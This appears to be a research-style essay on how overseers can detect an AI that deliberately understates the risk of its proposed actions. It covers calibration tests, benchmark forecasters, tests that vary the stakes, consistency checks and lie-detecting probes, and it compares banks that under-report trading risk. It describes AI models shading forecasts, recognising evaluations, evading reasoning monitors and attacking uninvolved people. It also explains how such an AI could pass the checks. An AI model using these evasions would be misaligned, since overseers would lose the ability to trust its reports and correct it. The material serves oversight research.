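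A faster search would have to find the worst group without examining every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning multicalibrated forecasts is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. In that problem, a program has to find a rule with some predictive power whenever a rule in a given class fits the data reasonably well. Kearns and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for checking whether a classifier treats many subgroups alike. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as combinations of features.

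Checking someone else's forecasts can be harder than producing good ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies an analyst who can quickly find the best-fitting group for any set of weights on the cases. This analyst can learn multicalibrated forecasts efficiently, but for some collections of groups, even approximating the multicalibration error of given forecasts is NP-hard. Estimation is hard because a group's forecasts may be too high at some stated values and too low at others. The paper's method for computing the exact error tries every combination of these directions, and there are 2^*m* combinations for *m* stated values.

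A stricter measure, "swap" multicalibration, avoids this by looking for a separate worst group at each stated value, which takes only 2*m* searches. If an AI states whole percentages from 0 to 100, that means 202 searches instead of about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Any AI that passes the stricter check also passes the ordinary one, but the stricter check generally needs more data.

These hardness results depend on unproven assumptions, and a well-known assumption of this kind has just turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a basic problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof refuting it, found by its AI and checked in the proof system Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI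 presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that takes subexponential time. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open. Hardness bounds that depend on the hypothesis need to be revised, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out.

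The results on multicalibration don't depend on it. Okoroafor assumes only that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which the new algorithm doesn't contradict. Kearns and colleagues likewise rule out only a polynomial-time method that always works. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues rely on cryptographic assumptions, and one of their claims needs rechecking. They state that the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. A bound that strong requires cryptographic functions that take exponential time to break. The new algorithm rules out such functions if they can be described by a formula whose size grows only in proportion to the length of the secret key, but more complicated functions could still support the bound.

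A search for miscalibrated groups may still work on a real record, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to look for mistreated subgroups, defined by 18 attributes, in a dataset on crime in American communities, and found that it worked well. An overseer can similarly fit a model that predicts the AI's forecast errors from the recorded features. Any pattern it finds is a reason to question the forecasts, but even if it finds none, they may still be miscalibrated for a group that the model is too simple to describe.

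### Testing many groups at once

An overseer who tests enough groups will always find one that looks bad. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, an honest AI fails about five on average and has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a group of 100 actions with a stated risk of 4%, it has these effects:

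| Groups tested | Harms needed to fail the AI | Chance of detection if the real risk is 22% | If the real risk is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 100 | 13 | 99% | 11% |
| 59,049 | 17 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 3.5 billion | 23 | 44% | almost none |

An overseer can still detect a gross understatement when testing tens of thousands of groups, but a moderate one soon becomes undetectable as the number of groups grows. The overseer should therefore test a short list of the most important groups first, at a significance level that leaves a good chance of detection, and then search more widely.

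The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results tend to rise and fall together. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) account for the overlap by drawing many random samples from the record, with replacement, and calculating how far each group's result moves from its original value. The largest movement in each sample, after scaling for group size, shows how large an error can arise by chance in any of the groups. They use these largest movements to set a confidence bound for every group, and all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability.

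In one example, they examined prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90% over 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input variable. They could state with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. The method gives smaller groups wider margins. Without this scaling, the bounds were useless for all but the largest ranges.

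An overseer who only wants to know where to investigate can accept some false alarms. Cherian and Candès also offer a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. They applied it to data on 6,781 people in 58 groups from COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending. They set the limit at 10% and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive rate selects cases by outcome, covering only people who did not reoffend, so it can differ between groups even if the forecasts are honest. For an approval record, the overseer should instead apply the method to the forecast error, *y* − *p*.

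The overseer can also split the record, searching the first half freely for the most suspicious group and then testing only that group on the second half. In the running example, about 50 of the dangerous actions would be in the second half. The forecasts predict two harms among them. Five would be enough to fail the AI at the 5% level, and about 11 occur.

### How many cases a check needs

The number of cases in the group matters, not the length of the whole record. The following figures give an 80% chance of detection, with at most a 5% chance of failing an honest AI, when the overseer tests only one group:

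| Stated risk | Real risk | Resolved cases needed in the group | Harms needed to fail the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22% | 19 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 1,800 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 300 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2 |

In the third row, an honest AI has a 3.7% chance of two or more harms in 300 cases. If the real risk is 1%, that chance is 80%. When the stated and real risks are both ten times smaller, the overseer needs ten times as many cases to see the same number of harms. Testing 100 groups instead of one, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the number of cases needed per group in the third row from 300 to about 800.

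All these figures assume independent outcomes. If outcomes within batches of twenty have a correlation of 0.1, the variance nearly triples, and the overseer needs roughly three times as many cases.

For catastrophes, the last column of the table matters more than the third. The overseer can't fail the AI until two catastrophes have happened, and on average three will have happened by the time the check has an 80% chance of success. When the stated risk is low enough, one catastrophe is sufficient. For example, if an AI states a 0.001% risk for each of 1,000 actions, the implied chance of any catastrophe among them is only 1%, so a single one discredits the forecasts, though only after the harm is done. A clean record is also weak evidence. After 300 actions without a catastrophe, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the average risk is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take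 about 30,000 such actions.

Several organisations that use the same AI could combine their records. If 50 hospitals each have 60 resolved cases of a certain kind, together they have the 3,000 cases in the fourth row. The overseer could also ask for forecasts of smaller failures that usually come before a catastrophe, such as a backup that doesn't start. If one such failure in 100 leads to a catastrophe, there are 100 times as many events to check. But the records would provide little evidence about the one-in-100 rate, and an AI could understate that rate instead.

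Outcomes are often missing as well, because nobody has looked into most actions. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate multicalibration error from a sample of confirmed positive cases and a sample of cases with unknown outcomes, if the overall rate of positive cases is known. Suppose 4% of the hospital's actions cause harm, and 11 of 20 confirmed harms come from a group that makes up a tenth of all actions. The estimated risk in that group is 0.04 × 0.55 / 0.1 = 22%, which the overseer can compare with the stated 4%. This works only if the confirmed harms are a random sample of all harms. If harms from the dangerous group are harder to discover, the estimate will be too low.

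### Dangers that no recorded feature marks

Every check in this section needs a recorded feature that is more common among the shaded cases than elsewhere. Suppose the AI recognises dangerous actions from a file it read while planning, and the file's contents aren't in the log. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly over all the recorded features, they make up about 10% of every group the overseer can define. Harm then follows 4% of the actions in each group, which matches the AI's forecast, so the AI is multicalibrated no matter how rich the collection of groups is.

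The overseer can't solve this by demanding calibration in every conceivable group. One such group is all the actions that caused harm, and any forecast of harm below 100% is too low for it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare two cities. For each of ten days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in the first city and a 20% chance in the second. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but had much gloomier forecasts. The complaint is unfair, because nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance. When an overseer finds a group that did worse than forecast, they likewise have to ask whether the AI could have identified that group beforehand.

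Some groups can be detected in the records even though no single feature defines them. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) treats groups as clusters of similar cases. If an action has a 70% chance of belonging to a cluster, given its features, 70% of its forecast error counts towards that cluster. The paper's method makes forecasts that are calibrated for all plausible clusterings at once. Halving its average error takes about four times as many cases, compared with eight times for an approach that finds the clusters first.

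But their model assumes that, once the recorded features are known, belonging to a particular cluster adds no information about the outcome. An AI that learned of the danger from an unrecorded file has information beyond those features. The overseer could start logging what the AI reads, which would turn some hidden features into recorded ones, but only for future actions and only if somebody thinks to extract the right feature from the log.

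## Telling withheld knowledge from ignorance

An AI that pools cases it could tell apart can leave the same record as an honest forecaster who knows less. An overseer who suspects the AI of withholding knowledge therefore needs evidence from outside the record, which can come from another forecaster or from a closer examination of the AI.

### A second forecaster of the same actions

Suppose the hospital in the running example hires a second, independent forecaster as a benchmark for the same 1,000 actions. The AI gives every action a 4% chance of harm. The benchmark forecaster is perfectly informed and gives 900 actions a 2% chance and the other 100 a 22% chance, so its expected Brier score is better by 0.0036. Luck can move a single forecaster's score by more than that, but both forecasters are scored on the same outcomes, so the overseer can cancel most of the luck by subtracting one score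 from the other for each action. The average difference has a standard error of 0.0015, so the benchmark's expected lead is about 2.4 standard errors.

A regression gets more out of the same data. Let *p* be the AI's forecast, *q* the benchmark's and *y* the outcome. The overseer fits

*y* = (1 − *c*) *p* + *c* *q* + noise.

If *c* is 0, the benchmark adds nothing to the AI's forecasts, and if *c* is 1, the AI adds nothing to the benchmark's. The benchmark's Brier score is better than the AI's by (2*c* − 1) times the mean squared disagreement between the two, so the benchmark scores better only if *c* is above ½. In the example, *c* is 1 with a standard error of 0.21, which puts it 2.4 standard errors above ½ but 4.8 above 0. An overseer who wants to know whether the AI's forecasts left anything out would test against 0.

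The choice matters most when the benchmark is mediocre. Suppose the benchmark can only narrow the dangerous actions down to a group of 300, so it assigns 22% to each action in that group and 2% to each of the rest. Its Brier score is worse than the AI's by 0.0044, so an overseer who compared only scores would dismiss the benchmark. Yet *c* is 0.28, 3.4 standard errors above zero. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) draws the same distinction between whether a language model should replace an existing forecast and whether its disagreements help correct that forecast's errors.

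The overseer can also check for cross-calibration, which means calibration given what the other forecaster stated. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that groups cases by the pair of forecasts they received. Among the actions in the example where the AI stated 4%, harm follows 2% of those where the benchmark stated 2% and 22% of those where it stated 22%. Only the benchmark's forecasts match the harm rate in either group. The benchmark's forecast therefore marks the dangerous actions, even if no other recorded feature does.

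Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes their test in the long run, whatever the other forecaster does, but the long run can be very long. Two forecasters choosing among five probability ranges can produce 25 pairs of forecasts, some of which rarely occur, and a forecaster fails if even one frequency falls outside its range. In a simulation by Strähl and Ziegel, a forecaster who always stated the right range passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 cases and 85% with a million. An overseer with a normal-sized record should therefore allow for chance within each pair instead of requiring every frequency to fall in its range.

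Strähl and Ziegel extend the idea to forecasts of amounts. A forecaster's probability integral transform (PIT) values should be evenly spread whatever another forecaster stated. In one of their examples, one forecaster knows how variable each outcome is, while another knows only how that variability is distributed and states the resulting mixture. Both are calibrated, but only the first stays calibrated once the other's forecast is taken into account. The same check could expose an AI that hides risky contracts by stating the same mixed distribution for every contract.

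If two coarse forecasters are both calibrated, comparing their forecasts can reveal that they are coarse even before any outcomes arrive. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one expert gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. The other gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 for the rest. Both can be calibrated only if it rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last thirds and never in the middle third. Usually, calibration only narrows down the possible probabilities.

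If a benchmark forecaster beats the AI, the information existed, but the AI may not have had it. The benchmark forecaster may have read maintenance logs that the AI never opened, or it may be better at interpreting the same documents. It may also have already known the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens when researchers test a language model on past events. Search engines return pages with later information despite date limits, and a model may know of events after its official cut-off date. The benchmark forecaster should therefore forecast before the outcomes occur.

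If the benchmark does no better than the AI, that is only weak evidence that the AI is honest, because the benchmark may lack the same knowledge the AI appears to lack. This becomes more likely as the AI becomes more capable than every available benchmark. The benchmark's forecasts may also depend on the AI's. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that a language model can match human forecasters by copying forecasts it found in its training data or search results. A benchmark that copied the AI's 4% in this way would never reveal the pooling.

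An overseer who only wants better decisions about these 1,000 actions can use the benchmark's forecasts without asking what the AI knew, but that question matters for all the actions the benchmark doesn't cover.

### The same question with different stakes

An AI's estimate of a risk shouldn't depend on what it stands to gain from the answer. The overseer can test this by giving the AI the same proposal in two separate sessions, once as a live request with a 5% risk threshold and once as an archived case with nothing at stake. If the AI states 4% for the live request and 22% for the archived case, it had the information, and the incentive changed what it reported. Comparing the AI with another forecaster can't provide such direct evidence of shading.

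Researchers who study dishonesty in language models use a similar definition. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a model dishonest under pressure if its answer contradicts its belief, as measured by its answer to the normal version of the question. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) infers belief from what a model states with high probability after the smallest change that removes the pressure, as long as no competing incentive remains. By that standard, the overseer learns the AI's estimate from the version with nothing at stake. Reversing the stakes, so that the AI gains from a refusal, makes any shading easier to notice but may push the forecast too high.

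The test needs no outcomes, so the overseer can run it without carrying out any proposals or waiting for harm. Using outcomes to detect shading from 5.5% to 4.9% takes thousands of cases. If the overseer instead asks about each proposal once in each version, and repeated forecasts of the same action vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about 140 proposals give an 80% chance of detecting the same shading.

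The overseer can also compare the AI's stated probability with its other choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' stated probabilities to predict their other responses, including decisions. For the strongest models, the stated probability alone gave most of the predictive accuracy that all the other responses gave together. If such a model states a 4% risk but recommends precautions that would be worthwhile only if the risk were at least 20%, the mismatch is worth investigating.

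A model's answer to a direct question can conflict with what it does. In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

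A forecast can also change with the stakes when the AI is withholding nothing. An AI that will carry out the action itself and be penalized for any harm may work more carefully, so a lower forecast of harm could be correct. The AI might also infer from a strict threshold that the system is fragile. The overseer should therefore specify how the action will be carried out and vary only things that have no bearing on the risk, such as the AI's reward for approval.

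A forecast that stays the same when the stakes change may still understate the risk. If training rewarded the AI for low forecasts, it may give them out of habit, even when nothing is at stake. A pass also applies only to the version of the AI that was tested, because further training can make an AI less honest. When Hu and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ordinary data with 1% bad medical advice mixed in, its honesty fell by 25% compared with the original model.

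### When the AI recognises the test

A changed-stakes test works only if the AI believes both versions of the question. If it suspects that the archived case is a check on its honesty, it can repeat its earlier 4%. If it suspects that the live request is also a test, it can answer 22% to both and go back to 4% when it thinks a decision is real. Either way, its two answers match and it passes.

Models have had some ability to tell tests from real use for a while. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that simple classifiers reading the internal state of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The classifiers also correctly identified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests already looked artificial to the model. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*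 that measured test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour, so a model that recognises a test probably looks more honest than it is.

The figures for newer models are higher. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. The share of runs in which a model wrote that it suspected a test ranged across the models from 57% to 83.7% on one test, and from 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models suspected a test much more often when there was one, but they were far from perfect at telling tests from real work.

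A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and scored how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the transcripts the score linked this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer would need to know the direction and size of this effect to correct the result of a changed-stakes test.

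The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

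More realistic tests help. AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri, the open-source testing framework it builds on. The overseer can also vary the stakes of real decisions at random, for example by drawing a new approval threshold each week, so that there is no separate test for the AI to recognise. But some real decisions will then use a threshold the overseer wouldn't have chosen, and comparing different actions takes more cases than asking about the same action twice.

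### Whether related forecasts fit together

The overseer can also ask several questions whose answers constrain each other. Suppose the AI says a software update has a 4% risk of causing serious harm. In other sessions, it says the update has a 25% chance of conflicting with an old patient database, with an 82% risk of serious harm if it does and a 2% risk if it doesn't. Those answers imply an overall risk of 0.25 × 82% + 0.75 × 2% = 22%.

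Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind and a common measure for them, based on betting. They treat the stated probabilities as prices in a market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *a* and gives its opposite a probability of *b*, the guaranteed profit is

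−2 ln [√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)].

The profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 100%. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers use as the limit for a violation. An AI that states a 4% chance of harm in one session and a 78% chance of no harm in another scores 0.083, well above that limit. An AI that lowers its stated chance of harm from 5.5% to 4.9% but honestly states a 94.5% chance of no harm scores only 0.0002. This measure can therefore detect a large understatement, but not a small one near the approval threshold.

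Consistency checks can be run before outcomes are known, so they suit forecasts of harms that are rare or slow to appear. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. They also tested whether consistent models forecast more accurately. Results on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For several other checks, the correlation on the news questions was close to zero or negative.

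Inconsistent forecasts are often careless. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites for more than half of the pairs, though it had nothing to gain. The overseer should therefore compare the AI's inconsistency on actions it is trying to get approved with its usual level, and look at the direction of the errors. Careless errors should go both ways, while shading should repeatedly put the overall risk below what the other answers imply.

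Consistent forecasts can be wrong or incomplete. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks. They also built a system that adjusts a model's forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the system targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A pooling AI can pass every possible consistency check by answering each question as an honest forecaster would without knowing the fact that separates dangerous actions from safe ones. Its answers pass because they all come from one coherent set of probabilities.

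These checks can therefore catch an AI only if it skews the forecast the overseer acts on without adjusting the others to match. Asking each question in a separate session makes such an inconsistency more likely. Paleka and colleagues also suggest choosing the checks at random, or having an adversarial AI look for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself.

### Reading the AI's internal state

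All the questioning so far relies on what the AI reports. A reviewer can also read its written reasoning, but that can mislead. In a British security simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, so it does not rely on the model's words. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out to be right, and compared the results with the model's stated confidence. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated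 confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time.

AUROC is more informative than calibration error for detecting withheld knowledge. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right forecast gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The probe's AUROC was 0.756 and the stated confidence's was 0.758, so the probe corrected the numbers but was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. This is evidence of miscalibration but not of pooling. With another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe reached 0.783 and the stated confidence only 0.691. The probe kept its advantage after runs where the reasoning had already revealed a probability were removed. That model's activations therefore contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence left out.

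None of these models had an incentive to misstate its confidence, so a gap between the probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence doesn't prove deceit. Models can be bad at expressing their confidence as numbers. The probe was also trained on outcomes, and it may combine pieces of information that the model never combined into an estimate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect lies, using 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contained a statement that the model believed to be false. After a model answers, they add a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores. They tried this on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was above 0.9 for five models, 0.83 and 0.81 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. The probes were not clearly better than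 a simpler measure, how much more likely the model was to admit a lie than to deny it. Both had a median AUROC of 0.91. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, which introduced seven of these models, had found probes ineffective.

An impressive AUROC can go with a poor detection rate once the overseer limits false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the runs of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its activations for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The detection rates varied widely:

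| Study and target | AUROC | False alarm rate | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: denial of a hidden goal, with the customers it applies to | 0.997 | 2% | 94% |
| The same model, with other customers | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*: falsification | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| The same, with a stricter limit | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |

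If the falsification probe worked equally well on the hospital's actions, then at a 2% false alarm rate it would flag about 57 of the 100 dangerous actions and 18 of the 900 safe ones. If the AI shaded only ten forecasts, the probe would flag about six of those and 20 honest ones, so most alarms would be false.

Shaded probabilities may also be harder to detect than the lies in these studies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes, rejected the idea of a universal deception detector, and found that probes did better when matched to a type of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect statements that are misleading but true, and an AI could make one by saying that "4% of actions like this cause serious harm". The overseer could close that loophole by asking whether 4% is the AI's best estimate for this particular action, given everything it knows. A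 false "yes" would be a lie of the kind these probes are trained to detect.

A probe can also fail because the AI is in a different internal state when the overseer takes the reading. The first two rows of the table come from one model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. When the model spoke to free users, the probe missed almost all its denials, and the researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that role. For the model that had learned to underperform in mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of that behaviour. An overseer who takes readings only in test sessions could therefore miss shading that happens only in live approvals.

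Probes become more useful when combined with changes to the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from their forecaster's prompts one at a time. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation, but the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

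An overseer could change the AI's reward instead of the evidence. If the AI honestly revises its estimate, the stated risk and the probe's reading should move together. If the stated risk drops from 22% to 4% while the reading stays the same, the AI has changed its report without changing its estimate. A consistent error in how the AI converts its confidence into numbers can't explain the drop, because it would affect the stated risk equally under both rewards. The overseer could also take the reading before the AI writes anything. In the forecasting experiments, probes applied at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

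## Evidence from banks and weather forecasters

Since the 1990s, large banks have been in much the same position as the hospital's AI. They forecast their own trading losses, regulators act on the forecasts, and a bank gains if its forecast is low. Regulators can't check what a bank privately believes about its risks, so they count how often its losses exceed its forecast.

### How a forecast sets a bank's capital

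A bank's 1% value-at-risk forecast determines how much capital it must hold against trading losses. The bank scales its one-day figure up to ten days, typically by multiplying it by √10, and averages the result over the past 60 days. It must normally hold that average times a multiplier of at least 3. With a multiplier of 3, a bank with a steady one-day value at risk of $50 million needs about $474 million.

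A lower forecast saves capital immediately. The main safeguard against understatement dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996), which sets out how supervisors should compare banks' forecasts with their actual trading results. They count the exceptions, the days with a loss above the value at risk, over 250 trading days:

| Zone | Exceptions in a year | Capital multiplier |
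|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75, 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

A bank in the green zone faces no special scrutiny. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, supervisors treat the model as inaccurate and may suspend it.

The test gives banks considerable leeway. A bank with exceptions on 2% of days, twice the promised rate, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. An accurate bank has an 11% chance of leaving it by bad luck.

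The higher multiplier may also do little more than cancel the saving. Suppose the bank understates its value at risk by 20%, which cuts its requirement from $474 million to $379 million. If its results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight exceptions a year. The multiplier then rises to 3.75, and the requirement returns to $474 million. By then the bank has had the use of $95 million that an honest bank would have set aside. The extra scrutiny is a further deterrent, but in a quiet year the exceptions may not occur.

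### More exceptions when capital is short

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks use this leeway. They hand-collected data from the public filings of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The data cover 497 bank-quarters (one bank's record for one quarter) from 2002 to 2013.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter | Share of trading days |
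|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.2% |
| Whole period | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| Expected if forecasts are accurate | 0.63 | 1.0% |

Over the whole period, the forecasts look accurate or slightly cautious. The researchers capped the most extreme quarters to get the figure of 0.54. Without the cap it is 0.58, or about 288 exceptions, compared with the 313 that accurate forecasts would have produced. Kupiec's test of the exception rate doesn't reject the forecasts as inaccurate. But forecasts that were far too cautious in calm years offset forecasts that were much too low during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed to know the banks' risks.

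The crisis could have caught honest banks by surprise, so the split alone is not evidence of shading. Begley and colleagues therefore regressed each bank's forecast errors on its equity capital (shareholders' funds as a share of assets) at the start of each quarter. They used equity capital as a proxy for the bank's gain from a lower capital requirement, which is greatest when the bank is short of capital, because raising new capital is then especially costly. An honest bank might take more or less risk when its capital falls, but its losses should still exceed its own forecast on 1% of days.

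A fall of one standard deviation in equity capital was followed by 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter, more than double the average. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating value at risk by about 20%. The capital requirement based on value at risk averaged $1.7 billion per bank in 2008, and a fifth of that is about $340 million.

The effect was also larger where a bank had more to gain. It was concentrated in banks whose trading risks were large relative to their capital, and it was nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen at least 5%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

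### Whether worse models could explain it

Banks that ran short of capital may have had worse risk models, so the regression includes a fixed effect for each bank, a constant that accounts for any permanent trait of the bank, such as poor modelling. The estimate then depends on how a bank's exceptions change when its own capital changes. Fixed effects for each quarter account for shocks that hit all banks at once.

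Fixed effects can't control for a model that deteriorated at one bank just as its capital fell. A bank unprepared for the crisis might have lost money, reducing its capital, and then continued to have exceptions because its model was out of date. Leaving out 2007, to allow banks time to update their models, barely changed the estimate. Controlling for the previous quarter's exceptions, a possible sign of an outdated model, reduced it by about 25%.

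The study's main answer to this objection uses the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with at most three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, so it has reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight can expect to be in the yellow zone anyway and has less to lose from another exception. The incentive to understate risk therefore jumps at the border, whereas the quality of banks' models should change only gradually.

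Banks on the yellow side had an average of 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 on the green side. Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, which should be more alike, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. Moving the border to other, arbitrary points produced no meaningful results.

This is suggestive, but it rests on only 24 bank-quarters on the yellow side. A bank with six past exceptions is also more likely to have a bad model than a bank with two, wherever regulators draw the border. When Begley and colleagues left out the crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and included the fixed effects, the effect of capital was indistinguishable from zero. Exceptions were so rare in the other years that a modest effect would have been hard to detect, but the evidence for shading comes mainly from the crisis, when honestly built models were also most likely to fail.

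Two studies of confidential daily data make the innocent explanation more plausible. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded the value at risk on fewer than 0.5% of days, so the forecasts looked cautious. But almost all of these losses fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and some were very large. At one bank, the average loss beyond the value at risk was more than three times the value at risk.

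O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (2014) found the same pattern at five large American banks. Over the whole period, the exception rate differed significantly from 1% at only one bank. Before June 2007 the rates were close to zero, and afterwards they ranged from 2.7% to 10%. All five banks' records failed tests for clustered exceptions.

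Both studies compared the banks with a benchmark, a standard statistical model called GARCH that predicts volatility from the size of recent swings. It used only each bank's past trading results, not its current positions. In the turmoil of 1998, the benchmark's value at risk rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. In the later crisis, the benchmark also had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks, and its exceptions didn't cluster.

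The banks' methods help explain why their forecasts reacted so slowly. Most of the five banks in the later study used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to the bank's current positions. The banks' data went back about three years on average. Three years contain roughly 750 trading days, so the 1% value at risk is close to the eighth-worst result, and several very bad days have to occur before the forecast fully reflects a crisis. Some banks also updated their market data only once a quarter.

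At two of the five banks, value at risk hardly responded to the crisis, and both banks reported several very large losses. Together, these could link low capital to exceptions without any shading, because large losses use up capital while a slow model keeps producing exceptions. However, the benchmark's results mean that the banks' own trading records contained a warning that their forecasts didn't reflect. A bank might keep a slow model because a quicker one is hard to build for tens of thousands of positions, or because the slow one saves capital, and a count of exceptions can't distinguish between these reasons.

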